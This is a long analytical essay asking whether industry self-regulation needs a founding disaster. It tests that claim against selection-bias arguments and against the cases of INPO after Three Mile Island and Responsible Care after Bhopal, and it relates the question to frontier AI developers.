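# Does Effective Industry Self-Regulation Need a Founding Disaster? Selection, Confounding and the Case of AI

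## What does the claim say, and what would count against it?

In industry self-regulation, the firms of an industry set rules for themselves and enforce them through a shared body, with or without state backing. Two of the best-known examples followed accidents. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to oversee safety at their plants. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies later set up Responsible Care, a program of environmental and safety codes. It is easy to generalize from such cases that an industry cannot regulate itself well until a disaster forces it to. If that is right, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose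 AI models, cannot yet regulate themselves well, because they have had no disaster on that scale.

### Who makes the claim

The strict version of this rule is hard to find in print, and scholars have mostly made weaker claims. Barnett and King's 2008 study of the American chemical industry, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, starts from the idea that firms in an industry share a fate, because one firm's accident harms the others' finances and reputations (spillover harm). Reviewing earlier research, they write that a sudden worsening of such a shared problem is "often the catalyst" for a self-regulatory body. Lobstermen in Maine, for instance, began to regulate themselves after a collapse of the fishery had closed important canneries. On this account, a crisis helps because it makes people notice a shared interest they need to protect and changes what they expect to gain by acting. But "often"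 allows for exceptions, and "catalyst" suggests that a crisis speeds up self-regulation that may well happen without one.

The works Barnett and King cite for the point include *Industry self-regulation* (Gunningham and Rees, 1997), which argues that self-regulation can work "at least in some contexts". The paper does discuss outside pressure, as one of five angles on the subject, but pressure is much broader than disaster.

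People from the nuclear industry come closer to the strict rule, mostly in how they tell their own story. After the BP oil spill, nuclear executives recommended INPO to other industries (Claims Journal, 2010). One of them said that nuclear companies know they "sink or swim together", a recognition the article dates to the aftermath of Three Mile Island. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, a talk by Ellis (2015), has a subtitle about why the system works and why nobody can replicate it. If other industries can't replicate it because they haven't had a Three Mile Island of their own, that is the strict rule, or close to it.

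Among writing on AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the claim. It observes that many industries adopted rigorous outside scrutiny only after serious incidents forced them to, and it expresses the hope that AI can do so without a catastrophe. However, it is about third-party auditing and is openly skeptical of companies that check their own work. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece by Bhardwaj from October 2026, argues against the strict rule. It says that AI companies already understand that they are hostages of one another, and that they should regulate themselves before a disaster happens. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a related argument about governments and the public. Computer Weekly reported his warning against waiting for a major AI disaster, because after one on the scale of Chernobyl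 people would demand that AI be shut down altogether. He could be right about that whatever one thinks about industry bodies.

So the strict rule is mainly an inference that readers draw from famous cases. It is still worth testing, because the pessimistic conclusion about AI depends on it. The weaker claim that crises often help gives an AI company no reason to think that trying to self-regulate now is futile.

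### Three readings and four boxes

The rule conflates at least three statements. The first is that a disaster is necessary, so no industry builds an effective body without one. The second is that a disaster is sufficient, so an industry that suffers one always ends up with an effective body. The third is that a disaster makes an effective body more likely, with exceptions in both directions. Only the first implies that AI developers cannot build an effective body yet. If the second were true, they could at least expect one to follow a disaster.

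Every industry falls into one of four boxes, depending on whether it had a disaster first and whether it got an effective body.

| | Effective body | Weak body or none |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster came first | Fits all three readings | Refutes "sufficient" |
| No disaster came first | Refutes "necessary" | Refutes neither |

A weak body founded after a disaster is a counterexample to the claim that a disaster is sufficient for effective self-regulation, but it has no bearing on whether one is necessary. If Responsible Care turns out to have done little for safety, it follows that a terrible accident does not guarantee good self-regulation, but whether good self-regulation can arise without one remains open. A single clear case of an effective body founded without a disaster (the bottom-left box) would be enough to refute the necessity claim.

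INPO, if it is as effective as its admirers believe, sits in the top-left box, where a case can refute nothing.

No single case can settle the third reading. Testing it requires comparing how often industries get an effective body after a disaster with how often they get one without a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that four in ten industries that had a disaster built an effective body, and one in ten of those that didn't have a disaster built one. The success rate would then be four times as high among industries that had a disaster, even though both strict readings would be false.

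The bottom-right box is probably the fullest of the four and certainly the worst documented. Nobody writes the history of a safety body that an uneventful industry never founded, and weak bodies that quietly folded are not much better documented. Judging only from the cases that lasted or became famous is survivorship bias, and it makes both rates hard to estimate.

### Choosing cases by how they turned out

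Political scientists have argued over this problem for decades, and their argument applies here almost unchanged. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, criticized the practice of picking out successes and looking for what they share. Many scholars had studied the fast-growing economies of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments tightly controlled labor, and concluded that repressing labor helps growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries on a four-point scale, from free unions to illegal or wholly controlled ones, and compared the scores with growth per person between 1960 and 1982. The pattern disappeared in this larger set, where repression accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth and more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly on average. Slow-growing countries had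 repressed labor just as often, but the earlier studies had left them out.

The same objection applies to anyone who concludes from INPO's founding after a disaster that disasters produce good safety bodies. They would also need to know how many industries had a disaster and did not get a good safety body.

Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, describes an exception. If the claim is that a condition is necessary, looking only at successes is the right procedure, because a necessary condition has to be present in every success. Failures are irrelevant because a necessary condition need not guarantee success. Dion argues that several of the studies Geddes attacked were making claims of necessity, in which case the charge of biased selection does not apply to them.

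Dion also works out how many successes it takes to be convinced. Let *p* be one's initial confidence that the condition is necessary. Let *a* be the rate at which the condition would turn up among successes anyway, if it were not necessary. After *n* successes in a row that all had the condition, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*ⁿ).

If we start at even odds that the condition is necessary, and it would be present half the time even if it were unnecessary, one success with the condition present raises our confidence from 50 to 67 percent. Four successes raise it to 94 percent and a fifth takes it past 95, so a handful of cases can be enough. But if the condition would be present 90 percent of the time anyway, one success raises our confidence only to about 53 percent, and passing 95 percent takes 29 successes in a row, according to Dion's table.

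For industrial disasters, the second figure looks more realistic. A dangerous industry that has run for several decades has very likely had a serious accident, whether or not the accident had anything to do with how the industry governs itself. Finding an accident in the history of a successful safety body is therefore weak evidence that the body needed it.

Dion also requires the researcher to choose the successes without regard to the supposed cause. Dion's example is Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which traces revolutions to crises of the state. Skocpol, a sociologist, came to the French case through a literature on European political development that already emphasized such crises, so the sample was biased toward the theory. The usual list of industry safety bodies has the same bias, because people retell the story of rivals who united after a reactor meltdown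 but not the story of a body that engineers set up when nothing had gone wrong, and which then worked. Looking only at successes is a fair test of necessity if the sample also includes successes with unremarkable histories.

### What counts as a disaster, and what counts as effective

Classifying cases requires definitions that are fixed before the cases are examined. Here, a founding disaster is a severe accident or collapse that happened in the industry before the self-regulatory body existed and that its founders were responding to. Severity has to cover damage to the industry as well as deaths, because Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time but did the industry enormous damage. Barnett and King note that, as of 2008, regulators had not approved a new American nuclear plant since the accident. The other parts of the definition rule out accidents in other industries, accidents after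 the founding, and old accidents that the founders were not thinking about.

A body is effective if it measurably reduces the harm it was set up to reduce, compared with what would have happened without it. Survival and good publicity do not count as effectiveness. The comparison is hard to make because accident rates in many industries fall over time anyway, so a drop after the body was founded may have had other causes entirely.

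Benefits to the member firms do not count either. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King calls Responsible Care a success "from a financial perspective", because after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the share prices of others. That benefit is real, but it is compatible with there being as many accidents as before. Barnett and King say that researchers studying several important self-regulatory bodies have found benefits to the industry but no evidence that the bodies limited members' harmful practices. They also warn against "bad functionalism", the habit of inferring what an institution does from the problem it might have been meant to solve, without checking conditions before and after.

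A case that Barnett and King describe in passing shows how much depends on these choices. Hotel owners at Niagara Falls formed a body that limited development because the scenery that attracted their guests was under threat. Nothing had collapsed yet, so by the definition above there was no founding disaster. Whether the body was effective depends on what happened to the scenery, so the fact that nearby hotels were more likely to survive does not settle it. Someone who counts a looming threat as a disaster would move the case up a row, and it could no longer be a counterexample.

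The strict rule can become impossible to refute. If someone points to an effective body with no disaster behind it, a defender of the rule can search the records until some accident turns up, or count a near miss, a scandal or a catastrophe in a neighboring industry. If that fails, the defender can say the body was never really effective. These moves keep the bottom-left box empty whatever the evidence.

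Stretching the definition can add cases where the supposed cause is present but the outcome is not, and Geddes and Dion disagree about whether such cases count against a theory. Geddes tested Skocpol's theory on Latin American countries by asking whether revolution followed within twenty years of defeat in war. It followed one defeat, in Bolivia, but not the other seven. Two revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, came without any defeat. Loosening "defeat" to some milder kind of foreign threat could rescue the theory, but Geddes argues that any measure loose enough to cover Mexico and Nicaragua would add dozens of cases of threat without revolution. Dion replies that those cases are irrelevant if the claim is only that threat is necessary for revolution.

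The reply is logically correct, but by Dion's own formula, a looser definition of a disaster weakens the evidence for the rule. As the definition loosens, *a* gets closer to 1, and at *a* = 1 one's confidence in the rule stays where it started, however many cases one collects. A defender who finds a disaster behind every industry therefore protects the rule from counterexamples but loses all the evidence for it.

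The claim can also be weakened to say that disasters are *almost* always necessary. This version is legitimate, and a single exception doesn't refute it, but it needs more evidence. If the condition holds in 95 percent of successes, and the rival hypothesis is that it would hold in 90 percent anyway, Dion's figure rises from 29 cases to 52, and nobody has that many effective industry safety bodies to study.

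### When two things merely go together

The third reading, that disasters raise the odds, is the most plausible of the three and the easiest to get wrong. *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) uses Geddes's own Latin American table to argue for taking it seriously. Skocpol's theory fits that table rather well if it is read as a claim about probability, because one revolution in eight defeats is a higher rate than two in all the periods when those countries were undefeated. But a difference in rates does not show that the disaster caused the outcome, and three kinds of third factor can complicate the inference.

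A confounder is an earlier factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two tend to occur together even if neither causes the other. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more schooling. In industry, the danger of the technology could be a confounder. A more dangerous technology makes a disaster more likely, and it also gives firms more reason to monitor each other, whether or not a disaster occurs.

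A mediator is a step on the path from cause to outcome. For example, salty food makes people drink more water by making them thirsty, but a long walk in the sun will also make them thirsty. The obvious candidate for a mediator here is legislative threat, the perceived chance that government will impose costly rules if the industry does not act. A disaster can raise that threat, and the threat can push firms into founding a self-regulatory body. If that is the path, anything else that raises the threat far enough might also lead firms to found one.

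A moderator changes how strong an effect is. Sunscreen, for example, reduces how badly an hour of strong sun burns someone. The number of firms in an industry may moderate a disaster's effect on self-regulation, because chief executives frightened by the same disaster can all meet in one room if there are a few dozen of them, but not if there are several thousand.

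## Did Three Mile Island make nuclear self-regulation work?

INPO is the best evidence for the idea that disasters produce good self-regulation. Before Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities did little to check on one another. Within two years of the accident all of them belonged to INPO, and over the following decades their plants became much more reliable and, by most measures, safer. That order of events is undisputed, but it is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from INPO, and how much of INPO's strength came from the accident.

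### From the accident to INPO

In *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, Ahearne blamed the accident of March 28, 1979 on hard-to-handle equipment, poorly trained or incompetent operators, and a regulatory process that lulled managers into neglecting their own responsibilities. Ahearne had been a commissioner at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. The accident nearly bankrupted the company that ran the plant, and the cleanup was on track to cost more than a billion dollars.

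In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main history of what followed, Rees credits the accident with spurring an extraordinary transformation in nuclear safety. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews. Officials said that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which John Kemeny chaired, reported in October 1979. The commissioners wanted strict government standards, but they also thought that obeying regulations does not guarantee safety, so they told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". This meant a program of independent evaluations and a system for gathering and analyzing operating experience from every plant, so that utilities could learn from each other's mistakes.

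The commissioners suggested that the "recently created" INPO might run such a program, so the utilities had begun to organize before anyone officially told them to. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, dates its creation to December 1979. Presumably the utilities had announced it before it formally existed. On December 7 President Carter also called on the industry to set safety standards and monitor compliance. INPO's founders tied their plans to that statement when they briefed the NRC, but they presented the institute as the industry's own initiative and preferred to speak of "benchmarks of excellence" rather than standards.

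There is very strong evidence that INPO would not have been founded in 1979 without the accident. Private companies had been free to develop reactors since 1954, but they created nothing like INPO in the 25 years before the accident, and then founded it within nine months. They may have acted partly out of fear of what the government might do next, but the accident gave them reason for that fear.

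### How INPO works

INPO inspects every nuclear site in the country about once every two years. In about 2010, 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, according to the oil spill commission. Each inspection team has about 20 members. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are employees of other utilities who join for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site watching people work, and another week or two writing up and reviewing its findings. It avoids checklists because INPO doesn't want plants to treat safety as ticking boxes.

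INPO then grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public. At a conference, usually in November, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room, without their staff, and shows them the grade of every site in the country. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. At the dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1, an honor that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award. About 40 percent of plants get a 1, and only 10 to 15 percent get a 3 or a 4.

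The exercise is meant to make a chief executive care about what happens in a control room hundreds of miles away, and it seems to work. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at the company's two Cook reactors but knew less about a pair of its coal units. Besides the embarrassment, a struggling plant also gets staff on loan from other utilities, which is easier to arrange because the companies mostly don't compete for the same customers.

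The utilities also face financial pressure from an insurer they jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants and the cost of interruptions. Insurance can make people less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout 2025) lists ways for insurers to counteract this, such as pricing each customer's risk individually and making cover conditional on good practice. NEIL uses INPO for both. It charges plants with high INPO grades less, and it requires its customers to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. As of 2011, no utility had ever tried to leave.

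A utility that ignores its peers, its insurer and its inspectors may still have to answer to the government. The NRC can order a plant to close, which INPO has no legal power to do. INPO's staff meet the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and they notify the agency if they find serious problems at a particular plant.

### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of INPO's power came in the 1980s at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. The oil spill commission's account describes it as a "formative moment" for INPO. INPO's complaints prompted the NRC to shut the plant, its harsh criticism then contributed to several executives losing their jobs, and the rest of the industry learned that INPO had "a great deal of clout".

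Correspondence from the time supports the second half of that story better than the first. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board a twelve-page letter with a numbered chronology of what had gone wrong. Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC and accepted most of the criticism.

Pate's chronology begins in December 1984, when INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance and told the company's two most senior executives. The inspectors returned ahead of schedule a year later and found the same problems. INPO gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". In April 1986, Pate met both executives privately. That autumn the inspectors saw some improvement, and INPO raised the grade to 4.

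On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. It heard this from General Electric engineers, six of whom the company running the plant had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to that company's managers, without result.

INPO had been issuing warnings for 27 months, but the plant kept running until whistleblowers went to a federal agency. INPO's grades and private meetings had led to reorganizations and improvement programs but had not stopped operators from sleeping in the control room. The oil spill commission describes a grade of 5 as triggering a shutdown, but in January 1986 it evidently did not. The insurer, NEIL, didn't stop the plant either, although Philadelphia Electric had instructed INPO in November 1984 to send NEIL every evaluation.

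INPO's inspectors had also missed the worst of the operators' misconduct, though they had noticed attitude problems. After an INPO manager finally got to read the company's internal interviews in December 1987, Pate concluded that conditions had been worse than anyone had told INPO. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

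After the shutdown INPO was much more aggressive, and arguably more demanding than the NRC. In August 1987 Pate told the board committee that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that its underlying approach to management had not changed and the improvements were unlikely to last. In September the plant got another 5. At a meeting in October the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganized. In a letter in January 1988, Pate called on the company to bring in outside talent and to hold senior managers accountable as well as operators. He also asked it to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners, the chairman of the NRC and every member of the board. By September 1988 the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania 1988).

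This was real power, but INPO was using it on a company with two idle reactors that needed a federal agency's permission to restart them. Peach Bottom is good evidence that INPO could strengthen a government sanction and extend it to the boardroom when the company would have preferred to blame the operators, but poor evidence that INPO could discipline a stubborn member alone. There may be better examples. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO persuaded some companies during its first 15 years to close plants or delay their start-up until they had fixed particular problems. Those cases would be stronger evidence if the public could examine them in as much detail as Peach Bottom.

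### What improved, and when

American plants became more reliable. In *Learning by Accident* (1996), David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell studied unplanned shutdowns at 47 plants from 1976 to 1991. About 70 percent of these shutdowns begin with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power puts extreme stress on equipment, which can cause a second failure after the one that triggered the scram. Fewer unplanned shutdowns should therefore reduce the chance of a serious accident.

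Counting shutdowns per year would be misleading, because plants spent more time out of service after the accident and an idle plant can't shut down unexpectedly. The risk also depends on how long a plant has been running and when it last had major maintenance. The economists therefore took 5,349 separate spells of operation and fitted a model in which the risk of an unplanned shutdown, after *t* days of running, is

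*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*a* + *bx*).

*h*₀(*t*) is a curve that all plants share, *x* describes the plant's recent refueling and repairs, *b* measures how much those affect its risk, and *a* is a number for each plant in each period. If a plant's *a* falls from one period to the next, its risk has fallen after allowing for maintenance and running time.

The table gives the results for the average plant and for three individual reactors. An average plant in 1976–79 scores 1.

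| Risk of unplanned shutdown | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 47 plants | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Peach Bottom 2 | 1.11 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Peach Bottom 3 | 1.27 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Three Mile Island 1 | 0.25 | (barely ran) | 0.37 |

The average risk fell by about half, but about three-fifths of that reduction came after 1985. In the first six years after the accident, the risk fell by 20 percent.

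Results for individual reactors suggest that the measure can miss serious safety problems. Three Mile Island 1, the undamaged twin of the reactor that melted down, had the lowest estimated risk of all 47 plants before the accident, even though it had the same valve flaw that played a major role in the meltdown. Peach Bottom 3 did better than average in 1980–85, when INPO's inspectors began to report that the plant was in decline. Estimates for single reactors are imprecise, so the exact figures matter little. Still, a plant can go a long time without unplanned shutdowns while its operators get into the habit of sleeping on duty.

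Other indicators improved over a longer period. According to the NRC, plants activated their safety systems about a tenth as often in 2007 as in 1985, workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level, and unplanned shutdowns fell nearly tenfold. Plants' capacity factor, the electricity they produced as a share of what they could have produced at full power, rose from 48 percent in 1971 to an average of about 90 percent in the decade to about 2011, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. This is the weakest of these figures as evidence about INPO, because the comparison starts eight years before the accident and capacity factors mostly measure economic performance.

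### Who gets the credit?

INPO did a lot that could plausibly have caused these improvements. By 1985 it had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million. It accredited training programs, and the industry's most visible changes were in training. David and colleagues report that training staff grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989, and that the number of full-scale control room simulators at utilities rose from 12 to 71 by 1988. The number of reactors grew by only 66 percent in the decade after the accident.

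The plants also improved faster in their second decade of operation than in their first. This is evidence against the explanation that they simply got better as their staff gained experience, because that kind of learning normally slows as a plant ages. The plants that had been riskiest improved most. Twelve of the 15 riskiest improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 safest, as one would expect if inspectors were concentrating on the worst performers.

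Part of that last pattern could be luck, because plants with an unusually bad record in one period tend to have a more typical one in the next. The economists reject this explanation because the safest plants did not get worse. But the average risk was halving at the time, so a plant that had been lucky could have moved back toward the average without getting worse. This possibility weakens the argument based on where the decline was concentrated, but it doesn't affect the overall decline.

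The bigger problem is that the NRC's work could explain everything in the last few paragraphs as well as INPO's could. In the year after the accident, the NRC introduced an action plan on control room design and operator training. It inspected plants more often, demanded more detailed reports, and from 1984 required utilities to report every event that called on a plant's safety systems. In the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years, which it had never done before. Both organizations made reducing scrams an explicit goal. David and colleagues say they cannot determine from their results how much of the improvement came from these efforts, and they do not try to separate INPO's share from the NRC's.

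Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat Three Mile Island as a natural experiment in regulation. In their account, the accident suddenly and permanently increased how intensively the NRC regulated safety, and it made state commissions more willing to stop utilities from passing operating costs on to customers. This is a reasonable way to study how regulation affected the industry, but INPO's own effect is hard to isolate because the same accident led to INPO's creation, stricter NRC regulation and tougher state commissions at nearly the same time.

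Researchers would normally get around this by comparing members with non-members. But every American utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there were no non-members to compare. Universal membership strengthens a safety body but makes its effect much harder to measure, and the same difficulty will arise in any industry with so few firms that all of them join. INPO also keeps its grades secret, so researchers can't check whether plants improved after receiving a bad one. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized INPO for inspecting some plants without enough rigor and has asked whether an organization funded by the industry can be impartial. Outsiders have little evidence with which to judge whether the criticism is fair.

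Researchers have measured effects where plants differed, but those effects came from sources other than INPO. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that deregulation and the accompanying consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales and found that safety improved at those sold.

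Hausman's explanation is that an independent owner loses a lot of money whenever a plant is down, and so maintains it better, while a utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to. The estimates are noisy because accidents and near-accidents are rare. Hausman also stresses that this depends on a strong regulator that can shut unsafe plants, since otherwise an owner might make more money by running them anyway.

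These sales came too late to explain the fall in unplanned shutdowns before 1991, but they probably explain some of the progress the NRC measured up to 2007. Financial incentives had also begun to change earlier. Davis and Wolfram note that by the end of 1990, sixty reactors in sixteen states were under some form of incentive scheme, which often gave higher returns to utilities whose plants ran well. Those schemes overlap with the period when shutdowns fell fastest, although studies at the time found they had mixed success in raising output.

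Political change is another possible explanation for the safety improvements, and it may have started before the accident. After 1954, the nuclear industry enjoyed a friendly regulatory and political environment, called the "uranium triangle". *Uranium Triangle* (2022) presents evidence that dismantling this environment made plants safer, and it questions the popular view of Three Mile Island as the main turning point.

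Government inspectors still make a measurable difference. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that the NRC tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices, and that doubling an inspector's experience raises a plant's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. That effect is small, but nobody has an equivalent estimate for INPO.

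INPO probably made plants safer. It would be surprising if regular inspections by knowledgeable people, better training and a steady exchange of information about mistakes had achieved nothing. But nobody has measured the improvement against what a stricter NRC would have achieved alone, so the reasons for classifying INPO as effective are a plausible mechanism and a good trend.

### Where INPO's later strength came from

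If the shock of the accident made INPO strong, INPO should have been strongest around 1980, when every executive in the industry remembered the meltdown vividly. Ahearne estimated that the impact of Three Mile Island halved about every two years, as Congress and the press lost interest. This is a former official's rule of thumb, not a measurement, but taken literally it implies that about a twentieth of the original impact remained by January 1988, when Pate wrote to Philadelphia Electric's board. Operator error had contributed to the accident, but Ahearne recalled that even while memories were fresh, utilities were generally unwilling to raise the requirements for operators by much, because better operators would cost more and might earn more than many managers.

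One possible explanation for the delay is that the reforms took time. Utilities had to build simulators, train a generation of operators and redesign control rooms, and INPO needed a few years to develop its inspection process. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 may also have renewed the industry's fear just as the shock of Three Mile Island was wearing off. If either explanation is right, disasters still deserve some of the credit for the improvement after 1985.

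But much of INPO's strength came from arrangements that outlasted the shock. NEIL's conditions for insurance gave every utility a financial reason to stay in, and the private ranking of plants gave chief executives a reason to care each year. The NRC's growing willingness to close plants reinforced both. Three Mile Island helped bring these arrangements about, and utilities might never have accepted the ranking without it, but once the arrangements existed, they could work without another accident. At Peach Bottom, INPO got its leverage from a shutdown order that the NRC issued because operators were asleep, not because a reactor had failed.

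## Why did Bhopal produce a weaker program?

Bhopal was a far worse accident than Three Mile Island but led to a weaker program than INPO, so the severity of a disaster does not by itself determine how strict self-regulation will be. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham 1994) reports that the gas leak of December 1984 killed at least 3,000 people and injured some 200,000, and some estimates of the deaths are several times higher. American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, which for years let each company grade its own progress and never expelled any for doing badly.

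### An idea older than the leak

Responsible Care started in Canada, before Bhopal. The chemical industry had attracted little public attention until 1976, when a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin over the surrounding countryside. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, describe how the industry then discovered it had a collective image problem. Dow Canada surveyed people at different distances from its plants in the early 1980s and found that only those within six kilometers had opinions about Dow itself. Those further away judged it by what they thought of chemical companies in general.

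The Canadian trade association's first response, in 1979, was a nonbinding one-page statement of good intentions. A dozen members signed it in 1983, after the extent of chemical contamination at Love Canal in New York State became clearer. Others held back, partly because their lawyers worried that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. In 1984 a poll revealed wide public distrust of the industry, and the Bhopal disaster followed. The association made signing a condition of membership that year.

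So Bhopal helped turn a voluntary promise into an obligation, but the promise was already five years old. Some later accounts get this order wrong. The Chemical Institute of Canada's *Responsible Care*, an article marking the accident's thirtieth anniversary, says the Canadian association created its principles "In 1979, following the Bhopal disaster", although the disaster happened in 1984. Anyone collecting examples of self-regulation prompted by disasters could easily repeat the error and count these principles among them.

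Still, the Canadian program isn't a clean example of effective self-regulation without a disaster. It followed the Seveso accident, and it was a one-page statement of good intentions with no enforcement.

American companies moved more slowly. Their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started an emergency-response program in 1985. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) dates the association's adoption of Responsible Care to 1988, while *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) dates it to October 1989, when the members ratified it. Either way, the chemical companies took at least three years longer to adopt it than the nuclear utilities took to found INPO.

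Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and the share with an unfavorable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. King and Lenox describe the program as a response to this decline, and Bhopal as the most prominent of the events behind it. Bhopal therefore counts as the American program's founding disaster, but the founders were responding at least as much to public opinion as to the failures at the plant.

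### What members had to do

About 180 companies, which made most of the industry's output, belonged to the American association in the late 1990s. All had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain activities but set no standard for the results. The pollution prevention code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

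Each company assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. The association assured companies in one publication that they could "move at the pace that's right for them". Its stated policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled any. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this leniency, because it often limits how severely competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

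Chief executives of leading chemical firms put some peer pressure on lagging firms at quarterly regional meetings, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's research slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*. This sounds like INPO's private ranking of plants, but the chemical executives had no inspectors' grades, only what each company reported about itself.

In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, tested the program's promise of openness. It phoned 192 participating facilities with nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58 percent responded, and that only 17 percent of those, about 19 facilities, answered all nine questions. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies, but these were not audits and did not look for breaches of regulations.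 When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

The Canadian association went further, requiring internal audits from 1993 and outside verification from 1994. It also asked one member to leave for not carrying out the program's public outreach requirements. Nobody has shown that this stricter version worked better. Canadian members cut their total emissions (excluding carbon dioxide) by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999, but Moffet and colleagues say that government reporting rules, a government-sponsored voluntary program and legal targets all contributed. In 1995 one member, Tioxide, received the largest penalty ever imposed under federal environmental law. But the contrast does show that Bhopal did not dictate the design, since two neighboring associations in the same industry responded to the same accident with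 different choices about whether to let outsiders check their members.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested two opposing predictions about a program with no real penalties. One was that it might work anyway, because companies would shame one another, absorb new values and share know-how. The other was that companies with something to hide might join for the good publicity and then do very little.

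They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal record of the chemicals that factories release, for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Some 130 of those firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Adding up pounds of chemicals would be misleading, since the inventory includes both poison gases and food coloring, so they weighted each one by its toxicity. A plant's emissions for the year were

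*E* = Σ *w* × *e*,

where *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical the plant released, and *w* is one divided by the number of pounds at which an accidental spill of it requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its size, separately for each branch of the industry and each year, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

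Members started out dirtier than other companies in the same branches, and they improved 0.045 points a year more slowly, on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. This difference is small but statistically significant. It lost significance when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's permanent characteristics, but that method can detect the program's effect only from the minority of firms that joined or left during the period. The evidence that members improved no faster than other companies is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved more slowly.

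Meanwhile, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members made faster cuts after 1990, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing the two groups would miss some of the program's benefit. Members may also have only looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

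The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's view that the program cost companies little and had no way to enforce its rules, and quoted him as "skeptical of the prospects of industry self-regulation".

Because companies chose whether to join, self-selection could distort any simple comparison of members and non-members in either direction. The program would look better than it was if companies that were going to clean up anyway joined to get credit for it, and worse than it was if companies that found their pollution hard to cut joined to get help.

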